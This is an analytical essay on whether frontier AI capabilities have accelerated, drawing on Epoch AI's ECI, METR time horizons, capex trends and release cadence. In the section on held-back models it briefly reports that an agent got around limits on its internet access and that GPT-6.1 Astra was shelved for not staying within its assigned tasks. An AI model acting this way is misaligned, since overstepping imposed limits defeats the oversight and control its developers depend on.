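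The example's weakest assumption is that research's share of computing power stays constant. When OpenAI's share fell from 74% to about half, research lost 0.17 orders of magnitude relative to total computing power. At Anthropic, the rise from 52% to 66% added 0.11. Each shift is several times larger than the 0.036 from faster capex growth. Performance per dollar has also improved unevenly, by 0.03 orders of magnitude a year until mid-2024 and by about 0.3 a year after that. A developer can therefore speed up or slow down its training far more by reallocating its chips, or by buying new ones in a year when performance per dollar improves quickly, than the industry did by raising capex growth in 2026.

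The example also leaves out the effect of spending on software efficiency. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments, and better-funded companies can hire more people to design them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI progress, includes compute and labour among the inputs to research. If software efficiency also grew 9% faster in orders of magnitude, the whole slope of the ECI would rise by 9%, or a little over one point a year. That is probably an overestimate, because in the same model new ideas get harder to find as research advances.

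### Could the chip boom of 2023 have caused the speed-up of 2024?

Spending takes time to produce models, so this year's capex should be compared with the models of 2027 and 2028, not with today's scores. Someone who sees spending as a signal of progress could therefore argue that the example compares the wrong years. Sales of computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and those chips would have been running by 2024, the year the ECI started to climb faster.

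The faster growth came at the right time to explain the ECI's acceleration, but it was too small. A year of sixfold growth instead of 2.5-fold growth adds a one-off 0.38 orders of magnitude. If all of it had gone into training, it would have raised the ECI by about 3.5 points, and the ECI should then have returned to its old rate of increase. Instead, the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 8 before, a difference of about 12 points over two years.

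There is also no obvious surge in training compute to link the chips to the scores. Epoch AI describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with a single rate, although companies have disclosed little about their leading models since early 2025. GPT-5, which dates from this period, is a direct counterexample to the argument that more training compute explains the higher scores. OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scored about 13 ECI points higher on the scale of the 2025 paper.

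The lag argument is stronger if the extra chips went into experiments. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for work other than final training runs, which may have helped it find better methods sooner. The logarithmic model would count those improvements as software efficiency, even though they came from spending. This is hard to test because no company publishes which discoveries depended on which chips.

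Capex growth jumped in 2024. If capability accelerates one to two years after capex does, the ECI should have risen faster in 2025 or 2026, but Epoch AI describes its rise since September 2024 as linear. This gives little support to the idea of such a lag, though it is only a rough check because chip spending had already begun to boom in 2023.

### Growth from a small base

A more promising explanation is that developers moved money to a new method without spending much more in total. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Developers trained them by applying reinforcement learning to an existing language model. Epoch AI assumed, when it estimated OpenAI's costs, that this extra training took 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the original model. The range is wide because outsiders know little, but at the low end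 OpenAI could increase reinforcement learning tenfold for a small fraction of the original model's cost.

A developer can afford to increase spending on one part of training very quickly if that part starts as a small share of the budget. In the following invented example, a developer's total training budget grows fivefold every year. It gains five points for each tenfold increase in pretraining spending and another five for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning spending. Reinforcement learning takes 1% of the budget at first, then 10%, then half.

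| Year | Total budget | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Points gained that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 6,250 | 6,250 | 7.0 |

In the first year, spending on reinforcement learning rises 50-fold while pretraining spending still grows 4.5-fold, so the developer gives up very little for a large gain. By the third year, reinforcement learning takes half the budget and can grow only as fast as the budget does, and progress settles at 7 points a year. Capability growth speeds up and then slows while total spending stays exactly on trend, so an observer could not have predicted either change from total spending.

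The history of the ECI partly fits this account. Ho and colleagues note that every model that advanced their frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They suggest that the rise of these models explains why a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low. But their estimated breakpoint falls several months before the first of these models appeared, so other improvements may have contributed.

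The account also implies that progress will slow once the cheap increases run out, but two years after the first reasoning models, the ECI is still rising at the faster pace. Developers may have started from an even smaller base than the example assumes, or found other methods to scale up from a small base. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have increased the capability gained from each unit of compute, in which case the faster pace need not be temporary. The ECI alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

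### When the same progress costs more

Spending can also accelerate because progress has become more expensive. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied this problem across several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the time of their study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had grown for decades without making progress any faster.

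AI training already resembles this case, since under the logarithmic model effective compute must grow exponentially to keep the ECI on a straight line. If something else in the model slowed down, spending would have to accelerate to keep the ECI on the same line. Training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 30-fold. If software gains fell to threefold, developers would need to increase training compute tenfold a year to maintain the ECI's slope.

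Something similar could happen once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. So far their computing power has grown faster than the world's because they started with a small share. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together hold 20% of the world total and quadruple their computing power each year while the total triples. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did. With chips improving by 49% a year, that would require capex to grow about 2.7-fold a year, which Epoch AI doubts is possible unless AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth. Investment could therefore accelerate sharply even if developers were only trying to maintain the present pace of progress.

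The return on each tenfold increase could fall too. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warned in an older report that returns to scale diminish sharply. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would raise it to about 80%, and a trillion to only 90%.

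Part of this flattening comes from the percentage scale, which cannot go above 100%. The odds of passing flatten less. The first tenfold increase in spending multiplies them by 1.6, the next by 1.3, and each of the three between a billion and a trillion dollars by about 1.3. After the first step, CSET's figures show the steady return per tenfold increase that the logarithmic model assumes. The figures also predate many improvements in method, and according to the report, users had already beaten these pass rates by using existing models more inventively.

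*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year for the leading models, but that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to run. Developers can thus spend more on each new record even as last year's record becomes cheap to match. A company's total spending covers both advancing the frontier and serving customers, who use existing models more as prices fall. Either cost can make total spending grow faster even if capability at the frontier keeps improving at the same pace.

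## Do public capability measures show an acceleration?

Public measures show one clear acceleration, in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. The ECI has since risen at a nearly constant rate. METR's time horizon grew even faster until early 2026, when the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably.

### Eight curves and four measures

The most direct test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures and checked which curve best predicted results left out of the fitting.

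Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two for the study, using the same kind of equation as the ECI. One combines several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, whose hardest problems are at research level. The other is based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Each curve implies something different about the pace of progress:

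| Curve | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | constant |
| Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | constant for each type, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one bend | constant, or changes once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | keeps rising |
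| Exponential | rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | becomes infinite on a particular date |

A flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly, so the researchers used expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve only to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions missed the scores of later models. Then they added the next model and repeated this until there were no later models left to predict. They chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

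For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. For WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions, so there was no sign of acceleration.

The broad result held up when the researchers prepared the data in other ways. In one version, they filled in the days between record scores with a sloping line so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. But when they dropped data points, a different curve often came out best, and several of the steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines.

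The study therefore gives good evidence against a single straight line since 2023, but weaker evidence about what should replace it. Separate lines would mean that progress sped up once and has been steady since, while a quadratic or exponential curve would mean that it is still speeding up. The researchers also chose how to split the data for the separate lines in hindsight, when they already knew that reasoning models had done well.

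### From 8 to 15 points a year, or from 6 to 14

Epoch AI has published two pairs of slopes for the ECI. The older pair comes from fitting two straight lines that must meet at a breakpoint to data up to December 2025. The newer pair comes from fitting a separate line to each of the two types of model in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| | Two joined lines | Separate lines by model type |
|---|---|---|
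| First record-setting model | December 2021 | March 2023 |
| Slower pace | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Faster pace | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | about 2.2 times |
| Date of change | 8 April 2024 | September 2024 |

The April breakpoint falls five months before the first reasoning models, but a fit that forces the two lines to meet cannot show a sudden jump. On the separate lines, the first reasoning models were almost five points ahead of the trend for other models in September 2024, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. The reasoning line, extended backward, meets the other line in early February 2024. Such a fit would therefore put the breakpoint too early even if nothing had changed until September.

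One model's date probably also moved the breakpoint. The older data list Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, in May 2024, with a score of 132. The newer data list two versions, one from May with a score of 127 and one from September with a score of 133. The older analysis seems to have given the September version's score to the May release. It used only 17 record scores, so a misplaced one just after the breakpoint could matter.

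Even without this problem, the date and size of the change are uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the joined-line fit on resampled data, 90% of the breakpoints fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and 90% of the speed-ups were between 1.3 and 3.1 times. Two lines fitted better than one in 80–90% of the resampled datasets, depending on the penalty for extra complexity.

The slower pace is also an average of two very different periods. In the older data, the best score rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. That is about 13 points a year, close to today's pace. Over the next 13 months, the best score rose by less than two points. Scores from before 2023 are rough because few benchmarks cover those models, but they suggest that part of the acceleration in 2024 was a recovery from an unusually slow year.

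### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons show an even larger speed-up. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged set of tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts:

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 |

The trend since 2019 includes the fast recent years, so the contrast with the earlier period alone would be greater. In March, METR lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% to correct an error, but this would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

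Epoch AI had estimated a smaller speed-up, of about 40% beginning in October 2024, by fitting two joined lines to METR's earlier results. Part of the difference comes from the change in tasks. On the old set, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes, which implies a doubling every 187 days between their releases. On the new set, the same two models have horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, which implies a doubling every 148 days, a pace about a quarter faster.

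When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, the ECI's rise of 14 points a year is equivalent to a doubling every 130 days, which is slower than METR's trend since 2024 but much faster than its trend since 2019.

METR's estimates for the newest models are also very uncertain. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with a confidence interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. METR needs tasks that the model fails in order to estimate its horizon well, and few of its tasks are long enough for that. The enlarged set has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as the old one, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as "nearly saturated".

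METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. At one doubling every 89 days, the best models would have passed 16 hours about five weeks later. The time horizon is therefore good evidence of faster progress up to early 2026, but we cannot use it to tell whether progress has sped up or slowed down since.

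### Steady progress since 2024

The ECI has no such ceiling so far, and its record score has risen at a nearly constant rate. In Epoch AI's September data, the record rose from 136.6 with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, then to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is 14.8 points a year in the first period and 14.9 in the second.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167, a new record. The trend up to June predicted 165.3 for that date, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. The score was slightly above the prediction but well within the normal scatter.

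The choice of endpoints can make 2026 look faster than 2025. The record rose by 12.6 points a year from OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and by about 16 points a year from then until GPT-6 Astra. But o1 was well above the trend when it came out, so measuring from it makes 2025 look slow. Starting from o1-mini, three months earlier, gives a pace of 14.8 points a year up to GPT-5.2 Pro.

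Two more models have since moved to the top of the index. Anthropic released one on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The other is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong's Epoch AI report *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

The trend predicts a record of 168 for 9 November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Suppose that Fable 5.2 scored 174, the top of that range. Adding that score to the fitted line would raise its slope only from 14.5 to 15.6 points a year, even though the record would have risen by seven points in just over two months, a rate of 38 points a year.

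Short bursts like this have happened before. The record rose six points in the three months between o1-mini and o1, then only two points over the next three and a half months.

New scores can also change after publication, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as more results come in. In June ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September the scores had risen to 162.5 and 161.7.

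A real acceleration would produce several records in a row above the line. If the pace had doubled after GPT-6 Astra to 28 points a year, for example, the record would rise above the 90% interval in early January 2027. One high score in November is not enough to tell an acceleration from a good model that came out a few months early.

### Could the tests have created the acceleration?

Neither the ECI nor the time horizon has a natural unit of capability, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. Around 2024, the ECI came to rely more on tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and models moved from METR's short tasks to its longer ones. If these newer tests and longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, both trends could get steeper at about the same time even if models improve at a constant pace.

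The best evidence against this explanation comes from models released around the same time. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and GPT-4.5, its last large non-reasoning model, two months later. On the September scale, o1 scores 142.7 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. The index scores both models on the same scale, so changes in the tests over time cannot by themselves explain the gap, and reasoning models really were better at some tasks.

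How general the change is remains in dispute. If the newer benchmarks favour step-by-step reasoning, the index will exaggerate the advantage of models trained for it, even when it compares models from the same month. WeirdML's straight-line trend does not settle the question. It could reflect a truly steady pace, since WeirdML is a single benchmark with no join between old and new tests. But it could also be straight because, as Epoch AI suggests, WeirdML misses the kind of progress that developers have made, since models get only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a real change.

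The objection also weakens the case that progress has been steady since 2024. If newer benchmarks cover a wider range of difficulty than the fitted curves allow for, they could make a real acceleration look like a straight line. The ECI is better evidence of steady progress if the mix of benchmarks has changed gradually, but it cannot prove this by itself. A long-running test that both old and new models can take without scoring near 0% or 100% would help, and Epoch AI says the shortage of such tests is the main limit on its study.

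### Tasks that a computer can check

The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks. A computer can often check the answers by running the code or comparing a number. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because no human has to judge each attempt. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

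According to this objection, the models did start improving faster, but only at some tasks. Those tasks are commercially important, since software is one of the main uses of AI. But the slope of the ECI may not reflect how quickly AI is approaching an office worker's abilities in every part of the job.

Hong provides some evidence of a gap. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work, and none of them met the standard it expects of an employee. High scores on the index therefore do not guarantee good work in an ordinary job. However, the test measured performance at only one time. The models could have improved much faster since 2024 than before and still have fallen short, and only the same kind of test on older models could show whether progress sped up.

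### Is progress about to level off?

Some researchers have argued that the apparent acceleration was the steep middle of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens out. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted such a curve to the METR time horizons of the 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. The curve's growth in minutes was fastest at its inflection point, on 6 June 2025, so if the curve was right, progress had already begun to slow.

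The S-curve fitted the data well, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential trend. But this comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its trend to the logarithms of the horizons. An error of a few minutes on a recent model matters a great deal when measured in minutes but very little when measured in logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data they had used to fit it.

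Later results rule out the simple S-curve, which levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's old estimates put OpenAI's o3 at 91 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 at 110 minutes in July, so the ceiling should be roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes on the new tasks in February 2026. The change of tasks explains some of the difference, but not enough to account for a result more than three times the ceiling.

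METR's original exponential trend was also too low. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025, it would have reached only about three hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out.

Ge and colleagues also propose a more complex model, which is harder to rule out. It treats the time horizon as the product of two technologies:

$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr)$$

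Here b is the capability of the underlying language model and r is the quality of its reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. When one technology flattens, the other can keep total progress going, so a series of separate advances can look like a single exponential. Progress levels off when the last S-curve does, unless someone finds another technology of similar importance.

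The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for the underlying model and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened. That is when METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models, so the time horizon cannot test the forecast directly.

The ECI offers an indirect test. On a logarithmic scale, growth in each part of the model starts to slow before its inflection point, because the same gain in minutes is a smaller percentage of a longer horizon. Since the ECI roughly follows the logarithm of the time horizon, under the model its rise should have slowed by the first half of 2026. It kept rising at the same pace instead, and GPT-6 Astra set a record 4.5 points above Fable 5 less than three months after that model's release.

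This is stronger evidence against the model's dates than against its basic idea. Reasoning may have had more room to improve than 15 data points could show, or developers may have found other improvements that the model leaves out.

### The timing does not follow spending

Capex growth also jumped in 2024, but most of that year's spending came too late to help train the first reasoning models. One coincidence in timing is also weak evidence of a link between investment and capability progress, since many other things about AI changed that year.

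The ECI's pace has hardly changed since then. Capex growth rose again in 2026, but the rise was too small and too recent to show up in the scores, so a visible acceleration that year would have had some other cause.

Spending data would also have done little to improve a forecast. A straight line fitted to the current estimates of the six record scores from o1-mini to GPT-5 rises 14 points a year. It predicts a record of 162.1 on Fable 5's release date and 165.4 on GPT-6 Astra's. The actual scores were 162.5 and 167.

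## Are new models coming out faster, and does that show faster progress?

AI developers release models at least twice as often as they did in 2023, and by one count nearly five times as often. Some observers treat this as evidence of faster progress. According to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, cited both more frequent releases and rising scores as evidence in a talk.

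But the record ECI score has risen at a nearly constant rate since September 2024. If releases have kept speeding up since then, each one must have brought a smaller improvement.

### Days between releases

ARK, an investment firm, used Artificial Analysis data to count the days between releases at the leading US laboratories. The median gap fell from 37.5 days in 2023 to 13.5 in 2024, rose to 17 in 2025 and fell to 11 in early 2026. As an investor, ARK may have an interest in showing rapid progress. Its count is also hard to reproduce, because Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots scores against release dates but doesn't list the gaps between releases, and the median depends on which models ARK counted.

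In his personal newsletter, *The Release Clock*, Segreto counts flagship model releases from seven developers, two of them Chinese. He finds 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026.

Among the models that Epoch AI had scored by September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had 8 releases in 2023 (from GPT-4 onward), 18 in 2024, 27 in 2025 and 18 by mid-August 2026. These figures count models that came out on the same day as one release.

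| Days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARK, median | 37.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 11 |
| Segreto, average | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Epoch AI's list, median | 28 | 22.5 | 8 | 12 |
| Epoch AI's list, average | 39 | 21 | 14 | 13 |

All of these counts show much shorter gaps than in 2023, but their trends for 2026 differ. On Epoch AI's list, the average gap has barely changed since 2025. The median gap rose because launches often came within days of each other in 2025 and have been more evenly spaced since. Tunguz, a venture investor, also found that the release rate at the major laboratories was flat from November 2025. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* cites a rolling gap between benchmark-leading models that fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

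Some of the disagreement comes from which laboratories are counted. If each laboratory releases a model every 60 days, three laboratories together release one every 20 days and seven release one every eight or nine days, although none works any faster. Segreto's seven include Moonshot, a Chinese developer whose first model on Epoch AI's list dates from July 2025.

Looking at laboratories one by one avoids this problem. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote that releases appeared to be speeding up at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else. He would expect this if AI had begun to help improve itself. *Plotting AI model release cadence* tests his claim and reports that releases are speeding up at two of five laboratories.

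On Epoch AI's list, only Anthropic is clearly releasing models more often. It had 6 release dates in 2025 and 7 by mid-August 2026, a rate of about 11 a year. OpenAI went from 10 in 2025 to a rate of just under 10 a year in 2026, and Google slowed from 12 to the same rate. Even so, OpenAI set four of the five ECI records between January and early September 2026, and Anthropic set one.

### Records and time in the lead

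Most releases do not advance the frontier. Between 8 and 16 July 2026, five developers released eight models that appear on Epoch AI's list, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. None beat the record Claude Fable 5 set in June.

Counting only the models that set a new ECI record gives a better measure of progress. Epoch AI's September list has 17 such models after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra brings the total to 18.

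| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1 (GPT-4) | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Records per year | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7.4 |
| ECI points gained | – | 16.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| Average gain per record | – | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| ECI points per year | – | 16.5 | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| Average days in the lead | 352 | 66 | 44 | 53 |

(Calendar years exaggerate the differences in pace, because records do not fall neatly at the end of each year. The last row leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which still held the record on 3 September.)

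The big change in frequency came in 2024, after GPT-4 had led for almost a year. In a July 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days, and that the median lead since GPT-4 was about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* concludes that new records now come faster but bring smaller gains. That fits 2025 well, which had one more record than 2024 but an average gain a third smaller. But in 2026, records have come slightly more often and the gains have also been larger.

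Across the whole period, more frequent records did tend to be smaller. Five models set records after waits of 84 days or more. Four of them (o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra) gained 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for the 13 records set after shorter waits. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's 352-day lead with a gain of just 0.3 points. Relative to waiting time, the two groups are much closer, at 19 points a year for the four models and 14 for the other 13 records.

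Some records beat the previous one by too little to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, although the 90% interval for its score runs from 148.9 to 152.5. Fable 5 holds a record in the September data, but in the data behind Epoch AI's July analysis it falls just short of GPT-5.5 Pro. If a new record had to beat the last one by at least a point, there would be five in 2024, five in 2025 and four in 2026 up to early September, so the number of records would no longer increase from 2024 to 2025.

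Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set another record in November. Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists the model's score as 174, about seven points above GPT-6 Astra's and at the top of the range that the earlier trend predicted. The size of the increase is uncertain because Epoch AI has re-estimated the index since September. Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than before.

### One large step or three small ones

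The pace of progress is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{points per year} = \text{records per year} \times \text{average gain per record}$$

Suppose the record stands at 150 on 1 January and a developer improves its best model by six points over the next six months. It could release the finished model on 1 July, raising the record to 156 in one step, or release two-point updates on 1 March, 1 May and 1 July. Either way, the record rises six points in half a year, a pace of 12 points a year. The second schedule produces three records instead of one, but progress is no faster.

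More frequent releases can still distort a trend line. The public record rises only when a model is released, while developers continue to improve their unreleased models in between. For example, their models might improve by a steady 12 points a year for two years, with a release every six months in the first year and every two months in the second.

Just before each release, the public record is six points behind the best unreleased model in the first year and two points behind in the second. Its average lag falls from three points to one, so the record gains two extra points just because releases are more frequent. A straight line fitted to the record's daily values rises about 13 points a year instead of 12.

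Daily interpolation, in which Epoch AI drew sloping lines between records, removes this effect. In the example, every record lies on the same straight line, so the fitted slope is exactly 12 regardless of the release schedule.

Fitting a trend only to release dates causes a different problem, because months with many releases count for more than months with few. Interpolated daily values give every day the same weight. The 2024 acceleration still appears in them, so more frequent releases did not create it.

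Interpolation cannot show progress that nobody published. It spreads the gain from one record to the next evenly over the intervening time, even if the developer made most of it in the final month. For the year after GPT-4, it shows almost no progress, regardless of what developers had achieved privately.

### Other reasons for more frequent releases

More companies now build models close to the frontier. For most of the time since late 2022, one or two laboratories at a time led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score that combines several benchmarks. By mid-July 2026, six laboratories had a model that scored above 50, and the leading model scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a similar convergence in ratings based on people's choices between pairs of answers. In March 2026, the ratings for Anthropic, xAI,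 Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another, at around 1,500.

More competitors lead to more releases, but OpenAI alone set 13 of the 18 ECI records after GPT-4, and eight of those broke a record it already held. Competition could still have pushed OpenAI to release its improvements sooner and in smaller steps.

Developers also update models after their original training, and these updates can raise a release count without adding much capability. On Epoch AI's list, GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024. Its August and November versions each added about 0.3 points. The May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.6 points lower than the March version.

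Other releases are smaller or cheaper versions of the same model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano 12 days after GPT-5.4, which added a release date but did not advance the frontier. Google sells Gemini 4 in three versions, named Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen. In a slide that Willison describes, Google recommends Carbon for the hardest projects but lists its score on the Artificial Analysis index as 60, one point below the cheaper Neon.

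The number of releases also depends on what counts as a new model. *Plotting AI model release cadence* counts 11 major OpenAI releases between early 2023 and mid-2026, while a tracker that Keenable cites lists 63 OpenAI releases. Version numbers don't help in choosing between these totals, because a higher number doesn't always mean a more capable model. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, scored slightly lower on the ECI than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

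Companies choose release dates for commercial reasons. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* interprets Google's move to monthly releases as an attempt to match competitors, because business customers no longer want to wait six months or a year for a new model. This is an analyst firm's opinion, but it would explain a faster schedule without any change in research.

Google's summer of 2026 shows that frequent releases need not mean rapid progress at the frontier. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that the company's flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had not appeared by early September, although its chief executive had promised it for June. Flash models are designed to be fast and cheap, and the first three of the four scored 154.4, 154.1 and 157.1 on the ECI, each at least five points below the record at the time. When Gemini 4 Neon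 came out in November, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Google's releases as still accelerating but called the model's gain small.

### Models that developers held back

Conversely, a laboratory can release fewer models to the public while its internal capability continues to rise. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities without human help. Partners in its Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix bugs before the public could use it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The data behind Epoch AI's July analysis include an early version of Mythos Preview without a release date or score, so that version could not count as a record.

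Developers held back more training and releases in the following months. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks.

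Shelving a model and pausing training both reduce the number of public releases, but they affect progress differently. GPT-6.1 Astra already existed when OpenAI shelved it, so the decision hid its capabilities without removing them. A pause in training delays new capabilities, so a drop in releases some months later would reflect a real slowdown.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released new leading models since October. Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical research. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that Anthropic had to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. Withdrawals do not affect the count of ECI records, which depends on when a model first came out.

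Release delays change the apparent pace of progress only if they get longer or shorter. If every model waits two months before release and capability rises 14 ECI points a year, the public record is always about 2.3 points behind but rises just as fast. If the wait grows from two months to six over a year, the public record gains only about 9 points that year, because it covers eight months of internal progress. When the wait shrinks, the public record rises faster than capability does. A jump like Fable 5.2's could therefore mean that progress sped up, or that Anthropic held the model back for less time than its predecessors.

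## Is there faster progress that public scores do not show?

At least at Anthropic, progress has probably been faster than public scores show. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of the company which concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Part of the evidence came from models that the public had not seen. But METR was also confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, the input that money buys most directly.

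### What METR examined

METR staff worked at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes long passages of their report. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, data on spending on AI agents over time and historical data on the efficiency of its training methods. METR also saw internal surveys and interviewed key staff about 15 times. The interviews left out the most sensitive topics.

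The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training recently, in July, August–September and September–October respectively.

KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. Anthropic invited the review while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and news of rapid progress might help sell them. METR drew its own conclusions and got most of the data it requested, but it said that its information was relatively narrow and that Anthropic declined a few requests.

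### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports the same result as Anthropic having made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

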